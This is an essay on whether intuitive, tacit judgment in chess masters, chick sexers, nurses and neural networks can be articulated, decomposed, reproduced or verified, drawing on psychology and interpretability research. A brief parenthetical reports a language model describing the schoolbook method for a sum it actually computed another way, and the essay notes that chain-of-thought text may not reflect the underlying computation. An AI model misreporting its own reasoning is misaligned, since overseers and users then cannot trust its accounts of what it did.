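# Whether intuitive and unconscious reasoning can be explained, broken into steps or reproduced in machine learning systems

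## What is claimed about judgments that cannot be put into words?

People often judge well without being able to say why. Chess is a clear example because players can usually find out afterwards whether a move was good. Viswanathan Anand, a five-time world champion, said in a 2023 interview for the podcast Conversations with Tyler that around 1991 he very often found the correct move, but "if you pin me as to why, I didn't really know". Magnus Carlsen, a later champion, described much the same thing in Business Insider's *Chess champion Magnus Carlsen told us how he decides*: "suddenly I make a move and I don't know why I did it".

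Neither man was guessing. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, in *We Know More Than We Can Tell*, reports studies in which the first move that came to a chess master's mind was nearly always the best one. Time pressure did not hurt the masters' decisions, while less experienced players chose worse moves under it. (Anand's intuition did let him down at times. He would get excited about a position, speed up, miss something and lose games that he later called ridiculous.)

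Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-born chemist who became a philosopher, built a theory of knowledge on cases like these. *The Tacit Dimension* (2009), the reissue of a book he published in 1966, starts from "the fact that we can know more than we can tell". His favourite examples are everyday ones. In *Tacit Knowing* (1962) he pointed out that people can recognise a friend at a glance, but any description they give of the friend will usually fit millions of strangers. British police at the time had witnesses build a composite picture from a file of 550 slides of eyes, lips, chins and other features, but the picture served as only one clue among others. Cyclists also keep their balance without knowing how, and some have an entirely wrong idea of how they do it.

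In *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, Polanyi (1966) also cites an experiment by the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary, who showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. People soon began to anticipate the shock when one of those syllables appeared, but they could not identify the syllables when questioned. Polanyi notes that another psychologist, Eriksen, disputed the finding in 1956 but accepted it in 1960.

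Polanyi explains this in terms of attention. A cyclist relies on many small clues from muscles and inner ear while attending to the ride as a whole. Attending to the clues themselves spoils the performance, as when a pianist who concentrates on his fingers can become unable to play. If that is right, introspection is a poor way to find out what a skilled judgment is based on.

Polanyi makes two claims that are easily confused. The modest one is that people can know how to do something without being able to say how they do it. He grants that motion studies can identify muscular acts the performer could not have named, and that somebody may yet find out how cyclists stay upright. The modest claim requires only that people could ride before anyone had found out. The more ambitious claim is that nobody can put such knowledge fully into words. Polanyi holds that motion studies are always incomplete,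 that no rules can account for how a scientist hits on a good idea, and that "wholly explicit knowledge is unthinkable". Anand's case supports the modest claim but leaves the ambitious one open, because someone else might be able to explain what Anand could not.

### The sceptical argument

A more discouraging conclusion lies a few steps from Polanyi's observation:

1. Some reliable judgments are ones that nobody can articulate.
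2. What nobody can articulate, nobody can decompose.
3. What nobody can decompose, nobody can reproduce or verify.

It follows that nobody can copy or check some reliable judgments, perhaps including the ones people most value in experts. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. It requires that nobody can put the judgment into words, not just that the expert can't.

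The three steps are a composite, but people have defended parts of them. Polanyi objected to the claim that cybernetics, an early science of control in animals and machines, could generate thought and feeling. The claim assumed that mental processes consist of explicitly identifiable performances, which a computer could then reproduce, and he thought this assumption was false. He would have refused to ascribe thought to a machine "however perfectly" it reproduced the outward actions, so a program that merely played chess as well as Anand would not have counted against his view. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus went further. As Lowney (2026) summarises him in *The Rise of the Machine*, Dreyfus claimed that computers could never drive cars, because driving relies on human skills that nobody can lay out as the explicit instructions a computer requires. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) raise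 the worry about checking in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, where they write that what makes a story gripping or a proof elegant can "resist articulation or verification".

### Articulating, decomposing, reproducing and verifying

Much of the argument's pull comes from letting four different achievements pass for one.

| Term | Meaning | What would count in Anand's case |
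|---|---|---|
| Articulate | State in words or rules what a judgment rests on | Anand, or someone else, gives the considerations that led him to the move |
| Decompose | Break a judgment into simpler parts whose combination yields it, whether or not the judge could name them | A psychologist finds the remembered patterns and short calculations that together produce his choice |
| Reproduce | Build another system that judges equally well, with or without an explanation | A pupil or a program chooses moves as good as his |
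| Verify | Obtain good grounds for trusting a judgment or the system that makes it | Analysis confirms the move, or a long record of results supports his choices in general |

Chess players often verify a judgment without being able to put the reasons for it into words. Shortly before one game of Anand's title match against Vladimir Kramnik, his assistant Radosław Wojtaszek showed him a rook move that would hold an ugly position, which Wojtaszek had spent the night checking. When the position came up, Anand did not trust the move but played it anyway, because "Radek told me it works. That's good enough". Wojtaszek's checking gave him grounds for confidence, though he had almost none of the reasons a textbook would give. According to Anand's conversation with Cowen, players had also always sensed something unsound in the King's Indian Defence but could not prove it until computers rated it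 as lost. He adds that computer evaluations contradict earlier ones every couple of years, so these grounds are good but not final. The sceptical argument needs some checking of this sort before it can start, because otherwise nobody could call the judgments in its first premise reliable.

Articulating without reproducing is just as common. Anand took his interviewer through a famous 2013 win against Levon Aronian, giving reasons for move after move, and a club player who learns those reasons by heart will still not play like Anand. Polanyi has a starker example. A cyclist who starts to tip over must steer into a curve on the side of the tilt, and he gives the radius *r* of that curve in terms of the speed *v* and the angle of imbalance *a*:

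$$r \propto \frac{v^2}{a}$$

A cyclist who doubles their speed must steer a curve of four times the radius to correct the same tilt. The rule is short and explicit, but Polanyi observes that nobody learns to ride by memorizing it. Giving a reason for a judgment also may not break it into steps. A chess master may truthfully explain an attack by saying "His king was weak", but this leaves the master's sense that the king was weak as unanalysed as the original hunch.

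Judgments can be reproduced without being put into words. Polanyi noted that chess players enter into a master's thought by replaying his games, and according to a passage in the Polanyi Society's *Glossary of Polanyi's Terminology*, apprentices pick up even those rules of an art that are "not explicitly known to the master himself". Computers now play chess so well that Anand expects people never to catch up, and their programmers did not need the reasons he could not give. But a good copy is not necessarily trustworthy. Anand says that intuitive players miss exceptions, positions in which what looks good isn't. An exact copy of such a player would miss them too, and no one could tell this from how closely it matched the player.

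Motion studies already show that an observer can break a skill into parts that the performer cannot name. Someone could try the same with a chess master by altering positions slightly and recording which changes alter the move. The master might still be unable to explain the choice afterward. Even if the method worked, it would not show whether the master's judgment should be trusted. Someone who knew exactly how a player weighs active pieces against lost pawns would still have to test whether those weights produce good moves. Nor would it make anyone else a master. According to Polanyi, a learner who has every part of a skill must still discover the knack of coordinating them.

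### Tacit knowledge, intuition and insight

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people show in what they do but cannot fully state. Anand still has it when he is asleep, whereas intuition and insight are events. Researchers disagree about how to define intuition and insight, as Zander, Öllinger and Volz (2016) acknowledge in *Intuition and Insight*, so it helps to settle on one meaning for each.

An intuition is a judgment that a person reaches without being able to report the steps that led to it. Gigerenzer adds that it comes quickly and rests on long experience, which distinguishes it from a random impulse. For example, a native speaker hears at once that "I could not agree to you" is wrong, often without knowing which rule it breaks. Zander and colleagues give the stock example of a statue offered to the Getty Museum in Los Angeles as an ancient Greek work worth millions. Experts tested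 it for a year and pronounced it authentic, but a former curator of the Metropolitan Museum in New York felt at a glance that something was wrong. Other connoisseurs then felt the same, though none could say why. Nobody has conclusively established whether the statue is ancient or a modern forgery, so this strong intuition, shared by several experts, remains unverified even though people tell the story as a triumph of intuition.

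An insight is the sudden arrival of a solution after a period without visible progress. In August 1949 a wildfire in Mann Gulch, Montana, threatened to trap a crew of smokejumpers, firefighters who parachute in, and none of their routines helped. One of them, Wagner Dodge, suddenly realised that he could burn a patch of vegetation ahead of the blaze and step into the ash, where the main fire would have nothing left to burn. He had never heard of anyone doing this. He survived, and escape fires are now taught as standard practice. Dodge could not have reported how he reached the idea, but he could have explained the idea itself in a sentence. The curator, by contrast, had a verdict but could not give a reason for it.

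Zhang, Lei and Li (2016), in *Approaching the Distinction between Intuition and Insight*, use a word puzzle to distinguish the two. A person shown "night, wrist, stop" may sense that a fourth word links the three, and this yes-or-no judgment is an intuition. Finding the word, "watch", can come as an insight. They also claim that tacit knowledge helps intuition throughout, but that it tends to hinder insight at first, because habitual associations keep the solver stuck, and to help only later, when weaker but relevant associations emerge.

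Real cases are harder to classify than puzzles. In the game against Aronian, Anand sat for 25 minutes unable to remember his preparation. Then he suddenly pictured a knight on a particular square, and he worked out by elimination which bishop move would make it possible. This resembles an insight, because he was stuck until the image came to him. But he had studied the line for an earlier match, so the idea probably came partly from memory.

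### Neural networks as experts that cannot explain

A neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers. It starts with a list of numbers that encodes the input, such as the brightness of each point in a photograph. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple fixed operation, and passes a new list to the next layer. The list a layer computes for one input is called an activation, and each position in the list is called a neuron. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with every input.

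A network's weights get their values through training. A program runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error. For large models, it repeats this over billions or trillions of examples. Nobody writes instructions for recognising a face, and programmers who had tried to write rules by hand for tasks like this had failed. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), early layers in an image network may come to detect edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers combine these into patterns such as faces, without anyone having specified either.

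A language model is a network that takes text and computes a probability for each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Software builds an answer by picking one, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Developers train the model on a huge body of text, then train it further by rewarding good answers.

Many language models now write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until ground and sits dry until drowned. A model that answers directly offers a sugar cube, while one that uses a chain of thought compares a pencil, coffee beans and a candle with the clues and settles on the coffee bean. The term refers only to the written text, which may or may not describe the computation that produced the answer.

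The likeness to Anand is fairly close. An image network that has learned to classify lung scans outputs a verdict without reasons. It learned from examples, much as Polanyi's medical students learned to see true shapes in a lung X-ray after weeks of struggle. Lowney extends the comparison, matching the inputs to Polanyi's clues and the output to their joint meaning. Between them, he says, lie "hidden layers" whose functions the programmers cannot directly see. He concludes that the outputs are too complex to decompose. This is the second premise applied to machines, and the opacity he describes does not establish it. The layers are called "hidden" only because they lie between input and output, and their contents are not concealed.

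Researchers can read and change every number inside a neural network, but they have no such access to an expert's brain. In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*, Chris Olah (2021) writes that a neuroscientist records from a limited number of neurons, cannot get the strengths of the connections even from a complete wiring diagram, and eventually loses access to the brain. Someone studying a network can record every neuron's response to millions of inputs, look up every weight, and share the identical network with colleagues to repeat the work. They can also delete a neuron, or force it to a chosen value, and see what changes. In one experiment Olah cites, deleting certain neurons in an image generator removed trees and windows from its pictures.

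Having a network's weights is not enough to understand how it works. Olah calls reading an algorithm off the weights "tricky", and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still describes the inner workings of models as poorly understood. But researchers can look directly for the parts of a network's computation and test what they find by changing them, whereas nobody can look inside Anand's mind to see whether his choice of move has parts.

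## What does psychology show about intuition and insight in people?

Psychologists cannot record every step of a person's thinking, but they can test whether the person's explanation of it is right. An experimenter changes one detail of a situation, checks whether the change affects what people do, and then asks them why they did it. If the detail made a difference but nobody mentions it, their explanations are incomplete.

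### Do people know why they decided as they did?

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, gathered many such cases. In one from 1931, the psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone holding one to reach the other, and asked people to tie the ends together. They soon found the easy solutions, such as lengthening one cord with an extension lead, and Maier kept asking for another. Once they were stuck, he walked past and casually set a cord swinging. Typically within 45 seconds, they tied a weight to one cord, swung it like a pendulum and caught it as it came near. When Maier asked how they had got the idea, they gave answers like "It just dawned on me". Under persistent questioning, slightly less than a third mentioned the swinging cord, and even they may not have been remembering it. Some participants had earlier seen Maier twirl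 a weight on a cord, a hint he had found to be useless, and all of them said that the twirling had helped and the swinging had not.

Nisbett and Wilson also ran their own experiments. In one, they had 81 students memorise word pairs, including "ocean-moon", and later asked them to name a detergent, among other things. Learning the pairs raised the average frequency of the intended answers, such as Tide, from 10% to 20%. The students could still recall nearly all the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason, saying instead that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mother used it. In another study, 52 shoppers judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position, and virtually everyone denied its influence when asked.

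People also reported being influenced by things that had no detectable effect. The researchers gave 152 students a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Cutting a description of the baby's messy crib made no detectable difference to how moving readers found the scene, but 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact.

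According to Nisbett and Wilson, people in these situations work out what would plausibly have caused their decision and report that, rather than remembering how they decided. Students who had not read the crib passage predicted almost exactly the effect that the others wrongly reported, as would be expected if both groups relied on common sense. (A language model has done something similar, describing the schoolbook method for a sum it had worked out in another way.) Nisbett and Wilson did not claim that people can never report accurately. They also said they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though their own predictions about what would influence people were no more accurate than the participants' reports.

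Critics have found weaknesses in this evidence. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that the data do not hold up once one allows for demand characteristics, the cues that lead people to answer as they think an experimenter wants. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, criticize the stocking study using an objection first made in 1978. If shoppers look from left to right and switch to each new pair that seems no worse than the last, they will end up choosing the rightmost of several identical pairs. Their reason would still be quality, as they said, and position would only set the order in which they looked. Otherwise one could say that a woman who picks the last of four apartments, which she happened to see on a Thursday, was unconsciously swayed by the day of the week. This seems a good answer to the stocking study, but it works less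 well for Maier's cords, where the hint came moments before the idea it prompted.

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied more constructively with a theory of when to believe what people say about their thinking. (Herbert Simon was also one of the founders of artificial intelligence.) They argued that people can report what they are attending to, or have just attended to, because it is still in short-term memory. For example, someone multiplying 17 by 45 can report the intermediate step of multiplying 45 by 7 to get 315. Someone adding 3 and 4 retrieves the answer directly from long-term memory, so there is no intermediate step to report. With practice, the intermediate steps of a task stop passing through short-term memory, so the person typically becomes about ten times faster and can no longer describe those steps.

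The theory implies that researchers should have people think aloud as they work, or question them immediately afterwards, about what went through their minds on that occasion. Many of the questions Nisbett and Wilson relied on came too late or were about something participants never had in mind, such as why they had behaved differently from other people. By contrast, when Dulany and O'Connell had people state a rule before placing each card in a sorting task, the placement matched the stated rule on all but 11 of 34,408 trials.

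Nisbett and Wilson disagree with Ericsson and Simon less than the titles of their papers suggest. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they are attending to and often know intermediate results. Ericsson and Simon accept that recognising something leaves no steps to report, and they cite chess grandmasters who leave out exactly this part when thinking aloud. So both pairs would expect Anand to give an unreliable account of how he found a move.

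Asking for reasons can also change the judgment. The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* describes an experiment in which students tasted and rated five strawberry jams. The ratings of students who had not analysed their reasons correlated at 0.55 with those of trained tasters, compared with 0.11 for students who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam. Polanyi gave the similar example of a pianist who falters when he attends to his fingers. But most of the students who gave reasons did so only after tasting all five jams, when their memories of the taste may have blurred. Five people who gave their reasons straight after each jam agreed better with the experts, though that sample is too small to be conclusive.

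### Learning a rule without being able to state it

In the 1960s the psychologist Arthur Reber devised a task that seemed to show people learning rules they could not put into words. He had them memorise strings of letters generated from an artificial grammar, a set of rules fixing which letters may follow which. He then told them that the strings followed rules and asked them to sort new strings by whether they obeyed the same rules. People did better than chance but could not state the grammar. Reber concluded that they had learned it unconsciously.

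Newell and Shanks think that researchers in this tradition have often asked about the wrong knowledge. People can sort strings fairly well by noticing that a new string resembles one they memorised, or by learning small parts of the rules, such as that a certain pair of letters often comes first. Several experimenters have found that these explanations fit people's performance better than the idea that they learned the whole grammar. If so, people cannot state the grammar because they never learned it.

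Newell and Shanks argue that a test of awareness must cover the information that drives the behaviour, which they call the relevance criterion. They also say the test should be reliable, meaning that irrelevant pressures such as wanting to look sensible do not sway the answers. It should be immediate, so that people have no time to forget, and sensitive, offering the same memory cues as the original task. They applied these criteria to several areas of decision research and found little convincing evidence of unconscious influence.

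That conclusion may be too sweeping, since people who can't fully describe their reasoning can still be aware of some of it. In one concept-learning experiment that Ericsson and Simon describe, people wrote down the rule they were using and then sorted a set of test items. A week later, they and other people who had never seen the task sorted the items using those written rules. The participants' second sort matched the newcomers' sorts more closely than it matched their own first sort, so they had known something in the first session that they did not write down. But all the sorts agreed closely, so they had written down most of what they knew.

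### Expertise as recognition

Simon's best-known evidence on intuition comes from chess. In 1973 he and William Chase showed players a position for a few seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory on an empty board. A master replaced far more pieces than a beginner when the position came from a real game, but this advantage almost disappeared when the pieces were scattered at random. (Later researchers found a small advantage for masters on random boards, perhaps because a few familiar patterns turn up by chance.) A master with a generally better memory should have done better on both kinds of board, so the advantage must have come from knowing what real games look like.

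Chase and Simon estimated that a chess master can immediately recognise between 50,000 and 100,000 patterns, and proposed that these patterns bring good moves to mind. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) reports that Simon later defined intuition as the recognition of patterns stored in memory. On this view, Anand finds the right move by recognising patterns, much as other people recognise a friend.

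Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies experts at work, found something similar among fire crew commanders. They usually thought of only one option, though he had expected them to compare two. They imagined carrying it out and adjusted it if they foresaw trouble. One officer saw a burning billboard on a roof, remembered another that had fallen, and ordered the crowd back. Banks (2021), in *Mechanisms of Unconscious Thought*, points out that this evidence comes from interviews held afterwards. The officers may have deliberated quickly and forgotten it.

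Recognition is unlikely to explain every intuition. Chudnoff's *In Search of Intuition* observes that some take work. Giuseppe Peano proved in 1890 that a curve can pass through every point of a flat surface. Most people feel sure this is impossible, because a zigzagging line seems bound to leave gaps, but the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot held that training can make such facts intuitive. Chudnoff also notes that an expert can sometimes give a beginner an intuition by pointing out what to look at. Two physics problems may look alike to a student because both involve a ramp, until a teacher shows that one calls for Newton's laws and the other for the conservation of energy.

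Some nurses in an intensive care unit for newborns could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive, but at first they could not say how. When Crandall and Getchell-Reiter questioned them closely about particular babies, the nurses were able to describe the signs they had been using. Some of these signs had not appeared in the medical or nursing literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Researchers confirmed the findings with nurses at a second hospital and developed a training course from the results.

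### The chick sexers

Telling male from female chicks on the day they hatch was long a textbook example of a skill that people can't put into words. Egg producers want to avoid feeding males, so they employ people who glance at a chick's rear end and sort about a thousand birds an hour. According to *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002), the experts claim that in many cases they have no idea how they decide. The Last Word on Nothing's *Thank God It's Sexy Friday* repeats one sexer's memory of a colleague saying, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel."

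Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, tried to find out what expert chick sexers were seeing. They watched and interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed some 55 million chicks over 50 years, and had him circle the important spot, a bump the size of a pinhead, on 18 photographs. In the circled areas, they noticed that the bump bulged outwards in males and was flat or hollow in females. They drew the contrast for Carlson, and he agreed that it could be used to tell the sexes apart.

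They then had 36 students and staff at two universities, none of whom had any experience with chicks, judge the 18 photographs. The people at one university spent about a minute reading a sheet that explained where to look and what shape to look for, while those at the other got no instructions. Both groups then judged the photographs again in a new order, and five professional sexers also judged them.

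| Group | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Beginners given the instruction sheet | 60.5% | 84% |
| Beginners given no instructions | 59.0% | 54.1% |
| Professional sexers | 72% | not tested again |

The instructed beginners also began to make the same mistakes as the professionals. The correlation between the two groups' accuracy on individual pictures rose from 0.21 before the instructions to 0.82 afterwards, which suggests that the beginners had learned much of what the professionals were using.

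The professionals claim more than 99% accuracy at work, which is higher than their score on the test. But the test photographs came from a guide to rare and difficult types, and the professionals could not gently squeeze the bump to see how it moves, as they can with a live chick. When Biederman and Shiffrar weighted each picture by how common its type is, the professionals scored 84.1% and the instructed beginners 89.8%. The researchers also tested their rule on the same 18 photographs they had studied to find it, so it might work less well on new ones. They doubted that their beginners could match professionals in a hatchery, where the job also takes deft hands. The professionals said they had needed two to six years to reach their best, much of it spent learning very rare types.

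Even so, the minute of reading taught beginners a good part of a skill that experts said they could not explain. None of the sexers interviewed remembered seeing a simple diagram like the one on the sheet during training, though some already described males as "round" and females as "pointy", so they had part of the answer. The first premise of the sceptical argument concerns judgments that nobody can articulate. An expert's failure to explain a judgment is weak evidence that nobody can, at least until someone has spent time examining it with an expert such as Heimer Carlson.

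### Does a sudden insight come from sudden thinking?

Insight raises a different problem, because solvers like Wagner Dodge can explain the solution but not where it came from. In *Intuition in insight and noninsight problem solving*, Metcalfe and Wiebe (1987) measured how close to a solution people felt by having them mark a line from "cold" to "hot" every 15 seconds as they worked. Some problems needed a single new idea. In one, a prisoner whose rope is half as long as he needs to reach the ground divides it in half, ties the parts together and escapes, and the solver has to realize that he split it lengthwise. Other problems needed routine steps.

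The first experiment compared insight problems with multi-step puzzles and had 19 usable participants. Warmth rose more gradually on the multi-step puzzles, but the evidence was thin. Metcalfe and Wiebe measured the rise in two ways and reported both differences as significant. By standard tables, neither reaches the usual 5% threshold in a two-sided test, and the weaker one misses it even in the one-sided test they used. The second experiment, which had 39 participants and used algebra as the routine task, was more convincing. The average difference was 0.35 on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means that every algebra problem produced a steadier rise than every insight problem. In the last minute before a correct answer, people felt they were getting steadily closer on algebra problems but barely closer on insight problems.

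They were also bad at predicting which insight problems they would solve. Their rankings of the algebra problems by likely success correlated with the results at 0.40, but for the insight problems the correlation was 0.08, which is indistinguishable from zero. The whole group's success rate predicted each person's results on the insight problems far better, at 0.77. In an earlier study, Metcalfe had found that warmth tended to build gradually when people were heading for a wrong answer, so a growing sense of getting close was, if anything, a bad sign. The pattern has not always held up. Later experimenters who let solvers say which of their solutions were insights found no difference in warmth between those solutions and the rest.

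Metcalfe and Wiebe claimed only that insight is sudden "at least subjectively". Flat warmth ratings show that people felt no progress, but they may still have been making some. Ericsson and Simon thought they usually were. They cite a 1937 study by Durkin, who had people think aloud while solving block puzzles. Solvers sometimes reported a flash of insight, but Durkin could trace the steps leading up to it in what they had already said, and wrote that "it can always be found to have developed gradually". Other researchers in the 1930s found that people solved geometry proofs and insight puzzles through gradual progress or trial and error. Maier's experiment is also consistent with gradual progress. The people who said the pendulum came to them in a single step did not report his hint, while everyone who described more than one step did.

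These findings are compatible with the warmth ratings. Someone who starts wondering about the ways a rope can be cut has made progress on the prisoner's problem, but cannot know it until the answer appears.

Brain recordings give some idea of what happens just before an insight. In a 2004 study, Mark Beeman, John Kounios and colleagues gave people three words, such as "pine", "crab" and "sauce", and asked for one that goes with all of them ("apple"). People pressed a button when they had solved it, then said whether the answer had come as an insight. When it had, electrodes on the scalp picked up a burst of fast electrical activity above the right ear about a third of a second before the button press. They picked up no such burst for the other solutions. Brain scans showed extra activity in the same region.

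The burst shows that insight solutions differ in brain activity as well as in how people describe them afterwards. It does not show that the solution was put together in a third of a second. Pressing a button takes a few tenths of a second, so the burst may mark when the answer reached awareness. The researchers also saw a change in slower brain waves more than a second before the press, so some difference had begun before the burst. Banks illustrates how gradual processing could feel abrupt by comparing it to water, which cools by degrees but turns to ice all at once.

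Famous anecdotes suggest that people can work on a problem unconsciously for days. The mathematician Henri Poincaré wrote that the answer to a problem he had put aside came to him as he stepped onto an omnibus. But Ericsson and Simon note that people may return to a problem briefly during the day and forget having done so. One early experiment supported the more ambitious claim that unconscious thinking leads to better choices than deliberation. After being distracted by anagrams, 60% of people picked the best of four imaginary cars, compared with 25% of those who had spent the time deliberating. A later experiment with almost 400 people found no such benefit, according to The MIT Press Reader. About 60% chose the best option whether they had deliberated or not. This removes the main experimental support for leaving complicated decisions to the unconscious, but it leaves Poincaré's case open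 because choosing a car is not much like proving a theorem.

### When can an intuition be trusted?

Daniel Kahneman, unlike Klein, came to study intuition through its failures. As a young man he assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, and felt sure he could tell how each would turn out. Results from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt certain about them. He went on to study the errors of professionals. Research in that field has produced formulas that imitate clinicians' judgments and outperform them. When Kahneman and Klein set out to write about their disagreement, they found that they mostly agreed.

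Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded in "Conditions for Intuitive Expertise: A Failure to Disagree" (2009) that an intuitive judgment deserves trust only when two conditions hold. The environment must be regular enough for some cues to reliably predict what will happen, and the person must have had the chance to learn those regularities through long practice with clear feedback. The person's confidence is not a reliable guide to whether the judgment is right.

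Chick sexers meet both conditions unusually well. Male and female chicks differ visibly, and experts check the live birds that trainees sort. When sexers disagreed about a bird, they cut it open on the spot and looked at its sex organs. In the 1960s one hatchery paid them a cent for each correct bird and charged them 35 cents for each mistake. A hatchery owner can check a sexer's record without hearing about the bump. The curators who doubted the Getty's statue were in a much worse position, because nobody may ever find out whether they were right.

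## Does being unable to explain a judgment show that it has no parts?

The chick sexers could not explain their skill, but somebody else could explain a good deal of it. Suppose that nobody can explain some other judgment, even after long study of the expert. According to the second premise of the sceptical argument, nobody can break such a judgment into simpler parts either, and the most obvious reason would be that it has none. That inference needs support, because a judgment may have parts that nobody can describe. Digestion, for example, has always had stages, though for most of history nobody could explain how it worked.

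### Reasons to think that skill does not come in pieces

In Polanyi's account of attention, clues contribute to a judgment only while the person attends to the whole. He calls awareness of the clues subsidiary and awareness of the whole focal. Someone who goes through the clues one by one is therefore no longer making the judgment that the list was supposed to explain.

But an observer may still be able to find the clues, as Polanyi does in one case. Someone looking at their own finger relies partly on what they see around it from the corner of the eye. Looking through a pinhole in a sheet of paper hides those surroundings, and the finger then seems less real. Polanyi partly decomposed the perception by removing one clue and noticing what changed.

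In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued against the idea that people perform every skilled act by applying a rule. If people acted intelligently only when they first thought of the right rule and then applied it, they would also have to choose the rule intelligently, because thinking of a rule is itself something people do well or badly. A chess player, for example, may remember that rooks belong on open files just when moving the rook loses the game. To choose the right rule, the player would need a rule for choosing rules, then another for choosing that one, and so on, and would never move. So at some point people must act well without consulting a rule first.

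Ryle's regress argument applies only to rules that someone has to consult, so it doesn't rule out parts that operate without anyone consulting them. For example, a pocket calculator adding 17 and 25 carries the one without first looking up a rule about carrying.

Hubert Dreyfus, who thought that computers could never drive, pointed to how people learn. He and his brother Stuart described a novice driver who changes gear when the speedometer reaches a number the instructor has given, and an expert who changes gear when it feels right. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) summarises his case against early artificial intelligence as the claim that skilled performance depends on embodied, situation-specific know-how that rules cannot capture. But the driver's progress has at least two explanations. The expert may still be following the instructor's rule too fast to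 notice, as Ericsson and Simon would expect after long practice, or may have replaced it with something that is not a rule.

In *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988), the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky distinguished a "conscious rule interpreter", which follows instructions in words as a beginner follows a recipe, from an "intuitive processor", which handles perception, practised movement, fluent speech and hunches in chess. Researchers had usually assumed that the intuitive processor also runs rules, and that these rules use the concepts people think with. Smolensky rejected both assumptions and proposed that the intuitive processor is a kind of neural network in which no single unit stands for an everyday concept. For instance, a 1986 network that learned the past tenses of English verbs represented the word "go" as a large pattern of activity over very fine features of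 sound, such as a rounded sound with a front sound before it and a back sound after it.

If he is right, nobody can give an account of an intuition in everyday concepts that is complete, formal and precise all at once. People can still describe it in those concepts, but the description will leave things out, stay vague or hold only approximately. (This was a hypothesis. Smolensky said that he was formulating the view rather than defending it, and he expected a serious test to take at least a decade.)

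This is probably the best reason anyone has given for thinking that judgments people can't explain have no parts, but it doesn't show that they have none. On Smolensky's view, the intuitive processor can be described exactly. A list of numbers, one for each unit, gives its state at any moment, and an equation describes how those numbers change. An intuition therefore has a great many parts, though a chess player would not recognise any of them as a consideration.

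The word "articulate" in the sceptical argument is therefore ambiguous. It could mean stating what a judgment rests on in concepts that the expert would recognise. There may well be judgments that nobody can articulate in this sense, but Smolensky describes how they could still have parts. "Articulate" could also mean stating what a judgment rests on in any terms, including equations. The second premise is then close to a truism, since anyone who found the parts could write them down. But the first premise becomes much harder to believe, because failing to explain Anand's move in the language of chess does not show that nobody could explain it in other terms.

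### What stops people from putting a skill into words?

The sociologist Harry Collins argued in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) that people use the term "tacit knowledge" for three different things.

| Kind | Example | What gets in the way | Is the obstacle one of principle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relational | The signs of infection that the nurses used before anyone questioned them | Secrecy, or nobody realising what needs saying | No |
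| Somatic | Balancing on a bicycle | Human bodies and brains cannot use the description in time | No, since someone else can still write the description |
| Collective | Cycling through the traffic of a particular city | The customs belong to a whole society and keep changing | Possibly, but nobody has shown it |

Collins illustrates somatic knowledge with a bicycle on an asteroid with very little gravity. The bicycle would topple so slowly that the rider could calculate each correction from a formula like Polanyi's. The formula also holds on Earth, but there the rider would fall before finishing the calculation. According to Chuma and colleagues, Collins allowed that somatic knowledge can become explicit when people reproduce it in a machine.

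Collective knowledge is harder to make explicit. A cyclist in traffic has to know how much room drivers expect and which glance means "go ahead", and people learn this by living in a place. Collins did not expect such knowledge to become explicit in the foreseeable future. His forecast does not prove that it can't, and it concerns how people learn these customs and keep up with them. A custom that can't be learned from a book can still consist of many smaller habits.

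Chuma and colleagues also describe a case in which a judgment disappears when it is read out in full. They built a computer memory that answers each query by a vote among many blocks and measures confidence by the share that agree. Sometimes two records collide at the same address, and the affected block abstains. The confidences multiply over a chain of lookups. At 0.9 per step, a two-step route scores 0.81 and a five-step route 0.59, so the memory favours direct routes although nobody programmed that preference. Repairing every collision makes the record of each lookup exact, but then every confidence equals 1 and the preference disappears.

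They compare this with Polanyi's pianist, who falters when he attends to his fingers. This case comes closer to an obstacle in principle than anything in Collins's list. Yet the memory's designers know every operation in it and can explain in general terms why it favours direct routes. The preference has parts, even though nobody can spell out all the details without stopping it from working.

### Would a full explanation just be an expert system?

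Quan Cheng, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, defends a stronger version of the sceptical position for language models. Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, starts from the history of expert systems, the leading approach to artificial intelligence in the 1980s. Engineers interviewed specialists, turned what they said into IF-THEN rules and had a computer apply them. These programs did well in some narrow fields but failed as a general approach. His argument runs as follows:

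1. Suppose that someone could fully explain a language model.
2. A full explanation would be a set of human-readable rules describing what the model does on every input.
3. Such a set of rules is equivalent to an expert system.
4. Expert systems are strictly weaker than language models.
5. So the rules cannot cover everything the model does, which contradicts the supposition.

Cheng concludes that the valuable abilities of language models are exactly the ones that no rules can capture.

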